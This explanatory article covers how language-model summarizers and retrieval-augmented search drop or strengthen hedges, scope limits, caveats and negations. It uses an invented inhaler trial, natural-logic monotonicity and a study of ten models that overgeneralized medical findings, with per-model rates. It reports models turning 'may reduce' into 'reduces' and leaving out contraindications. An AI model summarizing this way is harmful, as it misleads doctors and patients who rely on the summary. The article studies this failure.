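# How AI summaries and document search lose hedges, caveats and negations

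## What summarizers and document search do to a source

Large language models now summarize research papers, medical records and company files, and search systems pick out the passages from which those models answer questions. Along the way a claim often loses the words that limited it. The following trial report is invented, and short enough to show how:

> Inhaler X was tested for 12 weeks in 240 adults with mild asthma. It may reduce night-time attacks. No benefit was seen in smokers. It should not be given to people with liver disease. The trial was too short to assess long-term safety.

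Someone asks for a one-line summary of the trial report and gets "Inhaler X reduces asthma attacks". The summarizer has dropped the 12 weeks and the 240 adults as detail, and the last three sentences as side matter. It has also shortened "night-time attacks" to "attacks" and "may reduce" to "reduces". No single cut looks reckless, and every content word comes from the report. Yet the summary would mislead a smoker, a person with liver disease, or a doctor planning treatment that lasts for years.

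### Four kinds of qualifier

A qualifier is any wording that limits or reverses a claim. The trial report contains four kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Lowers the certainty of a claim | "may" |
| Scope restriction | Gives the people, times or conditions for which a claim holds | "in 240 adults with mild asthma" |
| Caveat | Limits, in a separate statement, how far readers can rely on a claim | "The trial was too short to assess long-term safety." |
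| Negation | Denies a claim | "No benefit was seen in smokers." |

Hedges, caveats and negations can overlap. The sentence about smokers denies a benefit and so also narrows the group to which the main claim applies. The liver warning is a caveat (a contraindication, in medical terms), but it depends on the word "not". Without that word, it becomes a recommendation to use the inhaler for people who should avoid it.

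A list of cue words is not enough to find qualifiers. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) marks each word that signals negation or speculation, and the text it applies to, in more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports and biology papers. The phrase "cannot be completely excluded" contains a negative word but expresses a possibility. Another phrase, "no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics", is ambiguous. It can mean that the patients' handling of steroid hormones was unimpaired, or that it was impaired for some secondary reason. A summary can therefore keep the word "no" and still lose the original negation, if "no" ends up applying to something else.

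In medicine, hedges can carry exact information, though some are only politeness or academic habit. Many systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question, rate their evidence with a scheme called GRADE, based on risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness and publication bias. The rating determines the wording. As *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* explains, "reduces" signals high certainty, "probably reduces" moderate certainty and "may reduce" low certainty. For very low certainty, reviewers write that the effects are very uncertain.

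Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, combines GRADE's certainty ratings with the size of the effect. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reprints its table of suggested wordings, in which "X reduces" the outcome means a moderate effect with high certainty, and "slightly" is added for a small effect. A reader who knows the scheme would take "Inhaler X reduces asthma attacks" as a strong endorsement. If the source said "may reduce", dropping "may" moves the claim from low certainty to high, skipping moderate certainty. An author of a single trial who writes "may" has not necessarily applied GRADE, so the word is not always this precise, but a summarizer should not assume that it is padding. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* recommends that systematic reviews state the certainty of the evidence wherever they report results, including in the abstract and conclusions,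 which people are most likely to read and reuse.

### How a language model writes a summary

Most summaries from language models are abstractive, meaning the model condenses the source and rewrites it in new sentences. An older kind of system might have copied a few whole sentences instead. Because the model rewrites the source, it can change a qualifier as well as drop it.

The text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the procedure conditional generation. The model takes in everything so far, here the instruction to summarize, the trial report and whatever part of the summary already exists, and computes a probability for every possible next token:

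P(next token | instruction, source, summary so far)

The system draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation. Suppose the summary so far is "Inhaler X", and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "reduces" and 0.3 to "may" (the numbers are invented). If the system draws "reduces", every later token continues a sentence that is already unhedged. A later phrase can still add a qualification, such as "in some adults, according to a short trial", but the basic procedure doesn't require one. The system keeps no list of the source's qualifiers and does not compare the finished line with the source unless someone builds in that check.

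Whether "may" survives therefore depends on the probabilities, which come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in enormous collections of text. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, including requests to summarize, and after that on pairs of responses of which a person or another model has preferred one. The source text influences each choice because it is in the context, but the model has learned how much weight to give the word "may", and nobody has set that weight by hand.

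*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the usual definition of an "unfaithful" summary, one containing information that the source does not support or that is inconsistent with it. The inhaler line can be hard to catch by looking for made-up content, because the drug, the attacks and the direction of the effect are all in the source. The fault is that its claim is stronger and broader than the source's. A summary claim that covers more people, times or conditions than the source claim is an overgeneralization, and researchers have tested many models for this fault.

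### How document search feeds a model

A summarizer usually receives the whole document. Many systems in offices, hospitals and law firms instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because no model can take in the entire archive for every question. The system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which answers from them. Jurafsky and Martin give three reasons for using RAG: without retrieved passages, a model makes up facts, has no access to private documents, and has no information from after its training.

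A hospital might hold the full version of the inhaler trial among thousands of other papers. In that version, the five sentences are pages apart, with the participants in the methods, the attacks in the results and the safety problems in the discussion. A doctor there might type, "Does Inhaler X work for asthma?"

Long before anyone asks a question, document search software converts each document to clean text and splits it into chunks, short passages of, say, 100 tokens each. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that a long document covers many themes, so a single representation of it blurs the details, and that usually only a fraction of the document is relevant to any one question. Some systems cut at a fixed length, others follow paragraphs or section headings, and many let neighbouring chunks overlap by a few words.

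An embedding model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give texts on similar subjects embeddings that are close together. The system stored the embeddings in an index that can quickly find the ones closest to a given embedding. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), practical systems often keep a keyword index as well, because embeddings are good at matching paraphrases but keywords are better for exact items such as product codes.

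When the doctor's question comes in, the system may first rewrite it as one or more search queries. It then computes an embedding for the query and scores each chunk against it, commonly with the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score(query, chunk) = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ

In an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers, the question is (0.8, 0.6), the chunk about night-time attacks is (0.6, 0.8) and the chunk with the liver warning is (0, 1). The attacks chunk scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the warning chunk scores 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. This method, called dense retrieval, works the same way in real systems, but with far longer embeddings and an index so that the system doesn't have to compare the query with every chunk. The designer chooses a number k, and the system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks and discards the rest.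 Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, regard this selection as the main decision in a RAG system because it determines which parts of the collection the model can use.

The scoring is fast because the system embedded each chunk in advance, without any knowledge of the question. It is also less accurate, because one list of numbers has to represent the chunk for every possible question. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that processes the query and a passage together, comparing their words, and reorders the results. Reranking a whole collection would take far too long, so rerankers typically process only the top 50 to 1,000 candidates. Shah and colleagues stress that a reranker cannot bring back a passage that the first search failed to find.

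Finally, the system pastes the remaining chunks into a prompt, adds a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and appends the question. The language model then generates an answer token by token, as it would a summary, except that its source is now a few fragments.

In newer systems, the model works as an agent that chooses when to search, what to search for and whether to search again. This gives the system more chances to find a missing qualifier, if the agent searches for it.

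### Where a qualifier can drop out

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* sorts the errors of RAG systems by the stage that causes them: splitting, retrieval, reranking or generation (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025). Qualifiers can be lost at any of these stages, and the inhaler trial illustrates each kind of loss.

When document search splits a source into chunks, it can separate a claim from its qualifier. For example, one chunk might contain "It may reduce night-time attacks" while another contains the qualifier that this applies to adults with mild asthma.

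A qualifier can also be intact in the index and never be retrieved. The doctor asked whether the inhaler works, but the liver warning is about who should avoid it, so it may well score below the cut-off. Reranking can also exclude a passage that the search did find. In one example from Leung and colleagues, a user asks which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search finds both judgments, but the reranker places one too low to reach the model, and the answer names the defendant sentenced to four years instead of the one sentenced to eight. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes evidence that the search tool cannot reach from evidence that the agent never requests. The liver warning could easily be of the second kind. A query as plain as "Inhaler X contraindications" might find it at once, but the doctor or the agent would have to send it.

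A qualifier can also be retrieved but not used, as when the chunk about smokers reaches the prompt and the answer leaves it out. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) describes a variant in which an agent gets back a list of short snippets and answers from those without opening the documents. An agent that did this with the trial would miss the limitations given in the full document.

Finally, the model can restate the claim more strongly, turning "may reduce" into "reduces" even though the hedged sentence is in the prompt, an error called certainty inflation. A summarizer that receives the complete document doesn't split or search it, so of these errors it can make only omission and restatement.

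The doctor sees the same confident line in every case, but the remedies differ. If a warning never reached the prompt, telling the model to preserve all hedges won't help. A better search engine might, but it won't stop a model from rewriting "may". General tools for diagnosing RAG failures help only partly, because their designers had ordinary factual answers in mind. *RAGExplorer* (2026), for example, attributes a wrong answer to the ranking only if the ranked results contain less than 70% of the relevant evidence sentences. Its designers chose this threshold, which is sensible for many questions, because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence. But a search that returned four of the inhaler trial's five sentences would pass at 80%, and the missing sentence could be the liver warning.

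### Truth, confidence and preserved certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about a claim in a summary that are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the model is confident in it, and whether it keeps the certainty of the source. This separation is right because a line such as "Inhaler X reduces asthma attacks" could be true, and the model could be confident in it, even if the source said only that the inhaler may reduce attacks.

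Suppose a summary of the 12-week trial says that Inhaler X reduces attacks in nearly everyone, and a large trial next year finds that it does. The claim would be true, but the summary would still be bad because the 12-week trial gave no grounds for the claim. A summary can also be faithful to its source and still be false, if it repeats a paper's overstatement of a weak result. Checking a summary against the facts is therefore a separate job from checking it against its source.

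*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities inside a model, the confidence its output expresses, and the confidence readers perceive. A system is well calibrated if its confidence in its answers rises and falls with how often they are correct. All of these are separate from the hedges in a source. A model can be almost certain that a trial report contains the word "may", and a good summary will then include "may" because of that certainty. A model that is unsure of its own reading might add "possibly" to a finding that the report states without qualification, which misrepresents the report even if it accurately reflects the model's uncertainty.

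Belem and colleagues put preserved certainty into a simple formula. Let c be the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is then

δ = c(output) − c(source)

δ is zero if the rewriting kept the same level of certainty, positive if it raised it, and negative if it lowered it. For example, δ is positive when the evidence is that "X may cause Y" and the conclusion is that "X causes Y". Calculating δ doesn't require knowing whether X causes Y or what happens inside the model.

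Qualifiers control more than certainty. "Inhaler X may reduce asthma attacks" keeps the hedge, and its δ could well be zero, but it omits the smokers, the liver patients and the 12 weeks. To keep the source's certainty in the sense that matters to the doctor, an answer has to preserve how sure the authors were, for whom, for how long and with what exceptions.

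## When leaving words out changes the claim

Every summary deletes words, and most deletions do no harm. Logical entailment is an exact test for finding the harmful ones. A deletion is safe if the source entails what remains, meaning that what remains is true in every situation in which the source is true. For example, "The trial lasted 12 weeks and enrolled 240 adults" entails "The trial lasted 12 weeks", so a summarizer can cut the enrollment figure. The test also covers replacing a word with a broader one, such as replacing "smokers" with "people".

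### Why "some" and "all" behave differently

The same cut can be safe in one sentence and unsafe in another.

| Source | Shortened version | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Some adults with asthma improved. | Some adults improved. | Yes |
| All adults with asthma improved. | All adults improved. | No |
| Most adults with asthma improved. | Most adults improved. | No |
| No smokers improved. | No people improved. | No |
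| Not all adults with asthma improved. | Not all adults improved. | Yes |
| Inhaler X may reduce attacks. | Inhaler X reduces attacks. | No |

Natural logic, which works on ordinary sentences instead of translating them into symbols, explains most of this table by monotonicity. Deleting "with asthma" enlarges the group to include adults without asthma. After "some", a true sentence stays true when the group grows, because the adults who improved are still in it. Logicians call this position upward monotone. The positions after "all" and "no" are downward monotone, meaning that a true sentence is sure to stay true only when the group shrinks. If all adults with asthma improved, then all tall adults with asthma did too, but adults without asthma may not have. After "most", a true sentence can become false whether the group grows or shrinks.

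Whether words can be safely deleted depends on where they are in the sentence. "All adults slept well" entails "All adults slept", but deleting words from the phrase right after "all" is unsafe. With "no", deletions are unsafe in both places, so "No adults slept well" does not entail "No adults slept". In "Not all adults with asthma slept well", "with asthma" can be safely deleted because "not" reverses the effect of "all".

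Leaving words out can make a drug look worse as well as better. If a summary cuts "in smokers" from "No benefit was seen in smokers", the sentence means that no benefit was seen in anyone.

"May" weakens the whole claim, whereas "with asthma" narrows the group it covers. Deleting "may" therefore presents a possibility as a fact. Some adjectives similarly weaken a single noun, so not all patients with "suspected asthma" have asthma.

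People who build language software have long known about this problem. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) reports that test sets for language understanding have included monotonicity for decades.

### Shortening sentences by rule

*Leveraging Linguistic Structure For Open Domain Information Extraction* (Angeli, Johnson Premkumar and Manning, 2015) applies these rules in a program that extracts facts from text as triples, such as (cats; have; tails). Short triples are easier to reuse, so the program shortens each one as much as it can without changing its truth.

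A trained classifier first splits a long sentence into clauses that can stand alone. The program then finds operators such as "all", "no" and "many" in each clause and works out whether each word sits in an upward position, a downward position or neither. Most deletions make a phrase more general, but a few make it more specific, as when "about 200" becomes "200". The program allows the first kind only in upward positions and the second only in downward ones, so that the shorter clause still follows from the original. From "all rabbits eat fresh vegetables" it extracts (rabbits; eat; vegetables), but from "all young rabbits drink milk" it does not extract (rabbits; drink; milk). A separate list stops it from deleting words like "fake", since a fake gun is not a gun.

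Grammar causes further trouble. "Alice went to the playground with Bob" can lose Bob, but "Alice is friends with Bob" cannot. The program estimates from a large collection of English books how often a phrase of that type accompanies that verb in similar contexts. If the proportion is p, the score for deleting the phrase is

s = 1 − min(1, p/K), with K = 1/3

A phrase that appears 10% of the time gets a deletion score of 0.7. One that appears at least a third of the time gets 0, so the program keeps it. The program rates the finished triple by multiplying the scores of all its deletions and the score for splitting the sentence.

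In a 2013 contest on extracting facts about people and organizations, the program would have scored 22.7 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 19.6 for a comparable official entry. Its score covers the whole pipeline, including the step that maps triples to the contest's categories, so it doesn't measure how often sentences stayed true after the program deleted words.

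The method can lose qualifiers in two ways. First, its clause splitter runs before the logical rules and was trained to recover known facts, not to preserve certainty. Angeli and colleagues give one example of a correct split in which "Dentists suggest that you should brush your teeth" yields "you should brush your teeth". The same step applied to "The results suggest that Inhaler X reduces attacks" would discard the hedge before any deletion rule applied. Second, the program treats every word as upward monotone when a clause contains no operator. It would therefore shorten "Arctic foxes turn white in winter" to "foxes turn white in winter", which is false of foxes in general.

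### Wording that is easy to get wrong

Dropping two words turns "no evidence of benefit" into "no benefit", which is a different claim. Suppose a trial in 20 smokers estimates that an inhaler prevents one attack a month, with a margin of error from four attacks prevented to two caused. The trial offers no good evidence of benefit, but a large benefit remains possible. If a trial in 2,000 smokers had a margin from 0.1 attacks prevented to 0.1 caused, that would be evidence of no benefit, or at least of none worth having.

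Having no evidence that an inhaler helps is different from having evidence that it doesn't help, and neither implies the other. If nobody has run a trial, only the first is true. If good trials conflict, there can be evidence that it doesn't help even though there is also evidence that it does. "No benefit was seen in smokers" is closer to the first, so "Inhaler X does not work in smokers" overstates the finding.

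**"Not significantly more".** Suppose that 12 of 120 people on an inhaler had headaches, against 8 of 120 on a placebo. A report could correctly state that headaches were "not significantly more common" with the inhaler, because chance could easily produce such a gap. Without "significantly", the statement would be false, because headaches were more common in the inhaler group. Deleting the word from a positive sentence is safe, since "significantly more" entails "more". "Not" reverses the entailment, so that "not more" entails "not significantly more" but not the other way round. Linguists call such a position downward monotone.

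**Stacked hedges.** The phrase "these results may possibly suggest" probably has more hedges than it needs, since "may" and "possibly" both express possibility, and a summarizer may reasonably remove one. But stacked hedges can also limit a claim in different ways. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) analyzes the sentence "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory". "Some studies suggest" limits the evidence, "may" lowers the certainty, and "declarative" limits the kind of memory, so a careful summary would keep all three.

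It is uncertain whether "possibly" adds any doubt that a reader would notice. Terranova and colleagues asked people for lower and upper limits on the confidence that a hedged answer conveyed. For English answers, the limits averaged 0.39 and 0.61. The researchers did not test stacked hedges separately, but ranges that wide suggest that dropping one of two near-synonyms matters much less than dropping the only hedge in a sentence.

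The entailment test requires knowing when a sentence would be true, which is hard to pin down for generics, statements about a whole category with no quantity given. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives examples that rule out the obvious definitions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true though males don't, and "Canadians are right-handed" is false though most are, so a generic means neither "all" nor "most". If a report states that 60% of patients improved, the percentage alone can't settle whether "Inhaler X helps patients" follows. It is safest for a summarizer to avoid creating a generic that the source doesn't contain. How people read generics is a separate, empirical question.

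Generics such as "Birds fly" support only provisional conclusions. A reader who is also told "Tweety is a bird" may infer that Tweety flies, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In strict deduction, whatever follows from a set of statements still follows after more are added. Most of the 28 language models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested either confused the two kinds of inference or treated generics as if they meant "all".

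### True sentences that mislead

A caveat often works as the penguin does, by cancelling a conclusion that a reader would otherwise draw. The entailment test can't detect its loss. A report that asserts several sentences entails each of them, so deleting a whole sentence almost always passes. (An exception is a sentence such as "The figures above are wrong", which withdraws what came before.) Deleting the last three sentences of the inhaler report leaves this:

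> Inhaler X was tested for 12 weeks in 240 adults with mild asthma. It may reduce night-time attacks.

Both sentences come word for word from the source. A doctor who relied on them could still prescribe the inhaler to someone with liver disease.

A summary can therefore have two faults. A distorted claim, such as "Inhaler X reduces attacks", is not entailed by the source. In a misleading omission, the source entails every sentence, but readers draw a conclusion that the missing text would have prevented. Many evaluations check only for distortion. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for instance, includes a grading prompt for checking whether the source supports a single summary sentence. The two-sentence version above would pass because the source supports each sentence on its own.

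In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) explained why readers draw conclusions from what is left out. He argued that people normally assume a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes giving as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. In his example, a reference for a philosophy job praises the candidate's English and regular attendance and then stops. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, although the letter contains no such statement.

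A reader of the shortened trial report reasons in a similar way. A competent summary would mention any contraindication, since it would matter to a doctor, so if none appears, there presumably isn't one. This conclusion depends only on what the reader expects, so it doesn't require the language model to have intentions. But the inhaler summary is more dangerous than the job reference, because the employer can see that something is missing and learns from it, while the doctor hasn't read the source and can't see the gap. Grice made a similar distinction, writing that someone who breaks the rule about giving enough information is "liable to mislead" if they do it quietly, whereas breaking it openly communicates something.

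US securities law makes a similar distinction. Justia's page on the Supreme Court ruling *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) explains that one of the main anti-fraud rules covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Texas Lawbook quotes the Court describing half-truths as statements that give "the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". A summary that never mentions the inhaler would be a pure omission, while one that reports its benefit but leaves out the liver warning is much more like a half-truth.

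To find misleading omissions, an evaluator has to compare what readers would conclude from the short text and from the full one. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for news previews, each a headline with a picture. A language model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone, and then from the full article. If the difference substantially changed the nature or implications of the event, the preview counted as misleading, even if it was factually correct. The readers were simulated, but human annotators agreed with more than 94% of the results. Even with access to the article, Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, caught only 42% of the misleading previews.

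True statements can also mislead when taken together. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of news stories and moral dilemmas among language-model agents, which then discussed each case for three rounds. The researchers gave GPT-5 the original facts that at least one agent still mentioned and asked whether these would support a misleading account. GPT-5 judged that they would in 58.4% of the news cases and 64.5% of the moral ones. These percentages rest on one model's judgment. Checking each surviving fact separately would have found no errors, because all of them were in the source.

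### "Every summary leaves something out"

There is a serious argument that a missing caveat is no error at all:

1. A summary is shorter than its source, so it has to leave something out.
2. Leaving something out cannot be an error in itself, or every summary would be wrong.
3. Deleting a caveat that has its own sentence is just leaving something out, since the source still supports everything that remains.
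4. A missing caveat is therefore not an error.

Some working systems follow this reasoning. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, to check AI-written clinical notes in production. The judge's prompt, printed in their paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors". The rule has a sensible motive, because a concise note can legitimately leave out much of what a patient and doctor discussed.

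In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch makes a related argument against a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which counted a summary as overgeneralized if it went beyond the wording of the original. Grawitch argues that readers expect a summary to interpret the original, not reproduce every caveat. This is a reasonable defence of omitting details, but some of the changes at issue also alter the claim. Turning "23% of participants reported X" into "people report X" makes the claim broader, which the need for brevity doesn't justify. Grawitch is more convincing in pointing out that the discussion sections of papers often generalize more than their abstracts do. If a summary covers the whole paper, the test should use the whole paper as the source.

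All three premises are true, but they establish only that some omissions are acceptable, so the conclusion that all of them are doesn't follow. Whether a particular omission is acceptable depends on whether the missing caveat would have changed what a reader may infer from the text that was kept. If a doctor treating an adult with mild asthma reads that Inhaler X may reduce attacks in such patients, the natural conclusion is that the inhaler is worth trying. Learning that the trial had 240 participants might affect how much the doctor trusts the result, but it wouldn't reverse that conclusion. The liver warning would reverse it for a patient with liver disease, and the finding about smokers would at least undermine it for a smoker.

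Research on news offers some evidence that what a text leaves out matters more than whether it leaves anything out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a model to classify omissions in real news and misinformation. Both left things out, but real news more often omitted complexity, while misinformation more often omitted comparisons and the views of people affected.

Regulators also require some short texts to keep certain caveats. Drug advertisements have very little room, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires those that promote a drug for a particular use to include its most significant risks. According to the FDA, drug advertisements must also by law contain information on side effects, contraindications and effectiveness, known as the "brief summary".

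A better objection is that the summarizer has no information about who will read the summary, and so no way to pick out the caveats that matter. Grice considered much the same problem. Speakers often don't know how a listener will use information, so they should include a detail if it is likely to answer a wide range of the listener's further questions. A contraindication easily meets that standard, but many other details are harder to judge. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With written grading rules, agreement rose to 0.66. The second comparison used different models and details, so the rules may not explain the whole increase, but people can evidently define importance in advance, at least partly. Fox and colleagues also tried a version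 of their prompt that flags a missing finding, medication or allergy if it is "material to the patient's care".

Keeping the important caveats need not take much space. Li and colleagues allowed at most three extra words when they corrected misleading headlines, and built their benchmark from cases where that was enough. If even that doesn't fit, the writer can note that the summary does not cover safety, so that readers don't assume there is nothing to report. The inhaler trial fits into one line: "Inhaler X may reduce night-time attacks in adults with mild asthma (12-week trial; no benefit seen in smokers; not for people with liver disease)." This omits the number of participants and the sentence about long-term safety, but a doctor can work out from "12-week" that the trial did not settle long-term safety.

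## Summaries that apply findings too broadly

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. Most of the models produced summaries with broader claims than the original texts. It is harder to say how much broader, because the published rates depend heavily on verb tense.

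### What counted as too broad

The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles reporting clinical studies. Half the abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from four multidisciplinary ones, including *Nature*. Four models from 2023 summarized all 200 abstracts, and six newer ones summarized the 100 medical abstracts in March 2025. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarized the full articles.

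Two researchers then looked for three kinds of broad claim about results, in the sources and in the summaries.

| Shift | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific or quantified group to a generic | Disinformation harmed "participants' climate change beliefs" | It undermines "individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| From past to present tense | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
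| From description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in heart patients | The diet "should be considered" for them |

Each text counted as "generalized" if it contained at least one broad claim of any kind, and as "restricted" if it contained none. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them, and agreement was high (0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

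The main rate is the percentage of summaries that generalize minus the percentage of abstracts that already did. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized, compared with 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries of them, so its rate is 69%. That is a net figure, since 71 summaries broadened a restricted abstract and 2 narrowed a generalized one.

### Rates by model

These are the results for the medical abstracts. The first two columns of figures come from a plain request for a summary, and the last column covers all three prompts for the models that received them.

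| Model | Generalized summaries, of 100 | Rise over the abstracts | Range across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 4 to 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 | 14 to 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 | 26 to 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 | 30 to 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 31 | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 45 to 60 |
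| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 | 56 to 73 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report in their abstract that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 applied findings too broadly in 26 to 73% of summaries. The 73% figure comes from a prompt that asked for accuracy, which raised the rate in most models.

The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. That is convincing for Claude 2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized summaries as there were generalized abstracts, and a test on 100 abstracts can easily miss a real difference. ChatGPT-4.5 produced only one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but is listed among the six models that overgeneralized significantly. Its p-value of 0.047 doesn't meet the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set for this analysis, and applying that threshold leaves five models on the list.

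Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to do worse. The best-controlled comparison is between the two LLaMA models, which the researchers accessed in the same way and ran at the same randomness setting. The rate rose from 31% in the older model to 69% in the newer one. The trend for OpenAI's models is less clear, because the rate rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o but fell in ChatGPT-4.5, and because the researchers ran the newer two on the ChatGPT website, with settings that OpenAI doesn't disclose.

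The rates are also specific to medicine. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized, including 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals, so a model had little room to broaden that group by this measure. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries included 33 more generalized texts than the abstracts did, and the medical half accounted for 30 of that increase.

### What one summary lost

One of the medical abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. LLaMA 3.3 summarized the finding as "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving glucose control in youths with type 2 diabetes. The summary kept the patient group and the outcome but changed most of the rest of the finding.

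| The trial's conclusion | The summary |
|---|---|
| A dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | No dose |
| Better than placebo | "Effective", with no comparison |
| Through 26 weeks | No time limit |
| In patients with or without metformin or basal insulin | No mention of other treatment |
| No effect on body mass index | No mention of it |
| "Was superior" | "Is" effective |
| No statement about safety | "Safe" |

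These changes are not equally serious. A short summary can omit the phrase about metformin and insulin, which shows that the trial included patients on different treatments. The 26 weeks matter much more because type 2 diabetes usually lasts for life. Without the comparison, a reader could think dulaglutide had done well against other drugs, when the trial compared it only with a placebo. Without the result on body mass index, a family could hope for weight loss. The word "safe" is an addition. Even if the trial found few side effects, that finding would apply only to the doses tested and to those 26 weeks.

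Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims in their sample still contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests", so a summary can keep a hedge and still apply a finding too broadly.

### Models against expert summarizers

People overgeneralize too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts. For each of the 100 full articles, they found the summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad generalizations, but the models' summaries did. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

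Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* turns this into "nearly five times as likely", as does the study's own abstract. An odds ratio doesn't mean that. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 expert summaries were generalized. The experts' odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives the models' odds, 3.23, or about 76 generalized summaries in 100. The models would then overgeneralize almost twice as often as the experts. If the experts' figure were 10 in 100, the models' would be about 35, or three and a half times as often. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates only when the outcome is rare in both groups.

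The larger an odds ratio is, the more it can differ from a ratio of percentages. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (2025) reported that generalized conclusions were 39 times as likely in LLaMA 3.3's summaries as in the abstracts. That is impossible, because the abstracts' rate was 20%, and 39 times 20% is 780%. The summaries' rate was 89%, about four and a half times as high. The 39 is an odds ratio from a regression that also allows for differences between abstracts. The study labels it correctly in a chart but makes the same mistake in its text, which reads "39 times".

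The 4.85 is an average over very different models. Converting the published regression coefficients gives odds ratios, relative to the experts, of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Versions of GPT-4 wrote two-thirds of the summaries in this comparison, while the Claude models, which did best on abstracts, wrote none.

The choice of experts also matters. Grawitch objects that *Journal Watch* is a narrow genre, written by clinicians for clinicians, and that other summaries serve other purposes. Peters and Chin-Yee concede much of this, noting that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate and might well overgeneralize more than these experts do. They also acknowledge that they never told the models to write as a specialist. The comparison shows that some popular models summarized clinical research less carefully than specialists writing for other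 doctors, but it gives no reason to think the models did worse than journalists. The finding is still useful because a doctor might use a chatbot in place of a service like *Journal Watch*.

### How much of the rate is tense

For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee published counts for each kind of shift. These are the figures for a plain request, out of 200 abstracts:

| Shift | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA 2 | Claude 2 |
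|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overgeneralizations | 23 | 41 | 43 | 10 |
| Past to present tense | 23 | 41 | 43 | 10 |
| Specific to generic | 31 | 51 | 53 | 13 |
| Description to recommendation | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The first two rows are identical, both here and for the other two prompts. Their counts of summaries that narrowed a claim also match.

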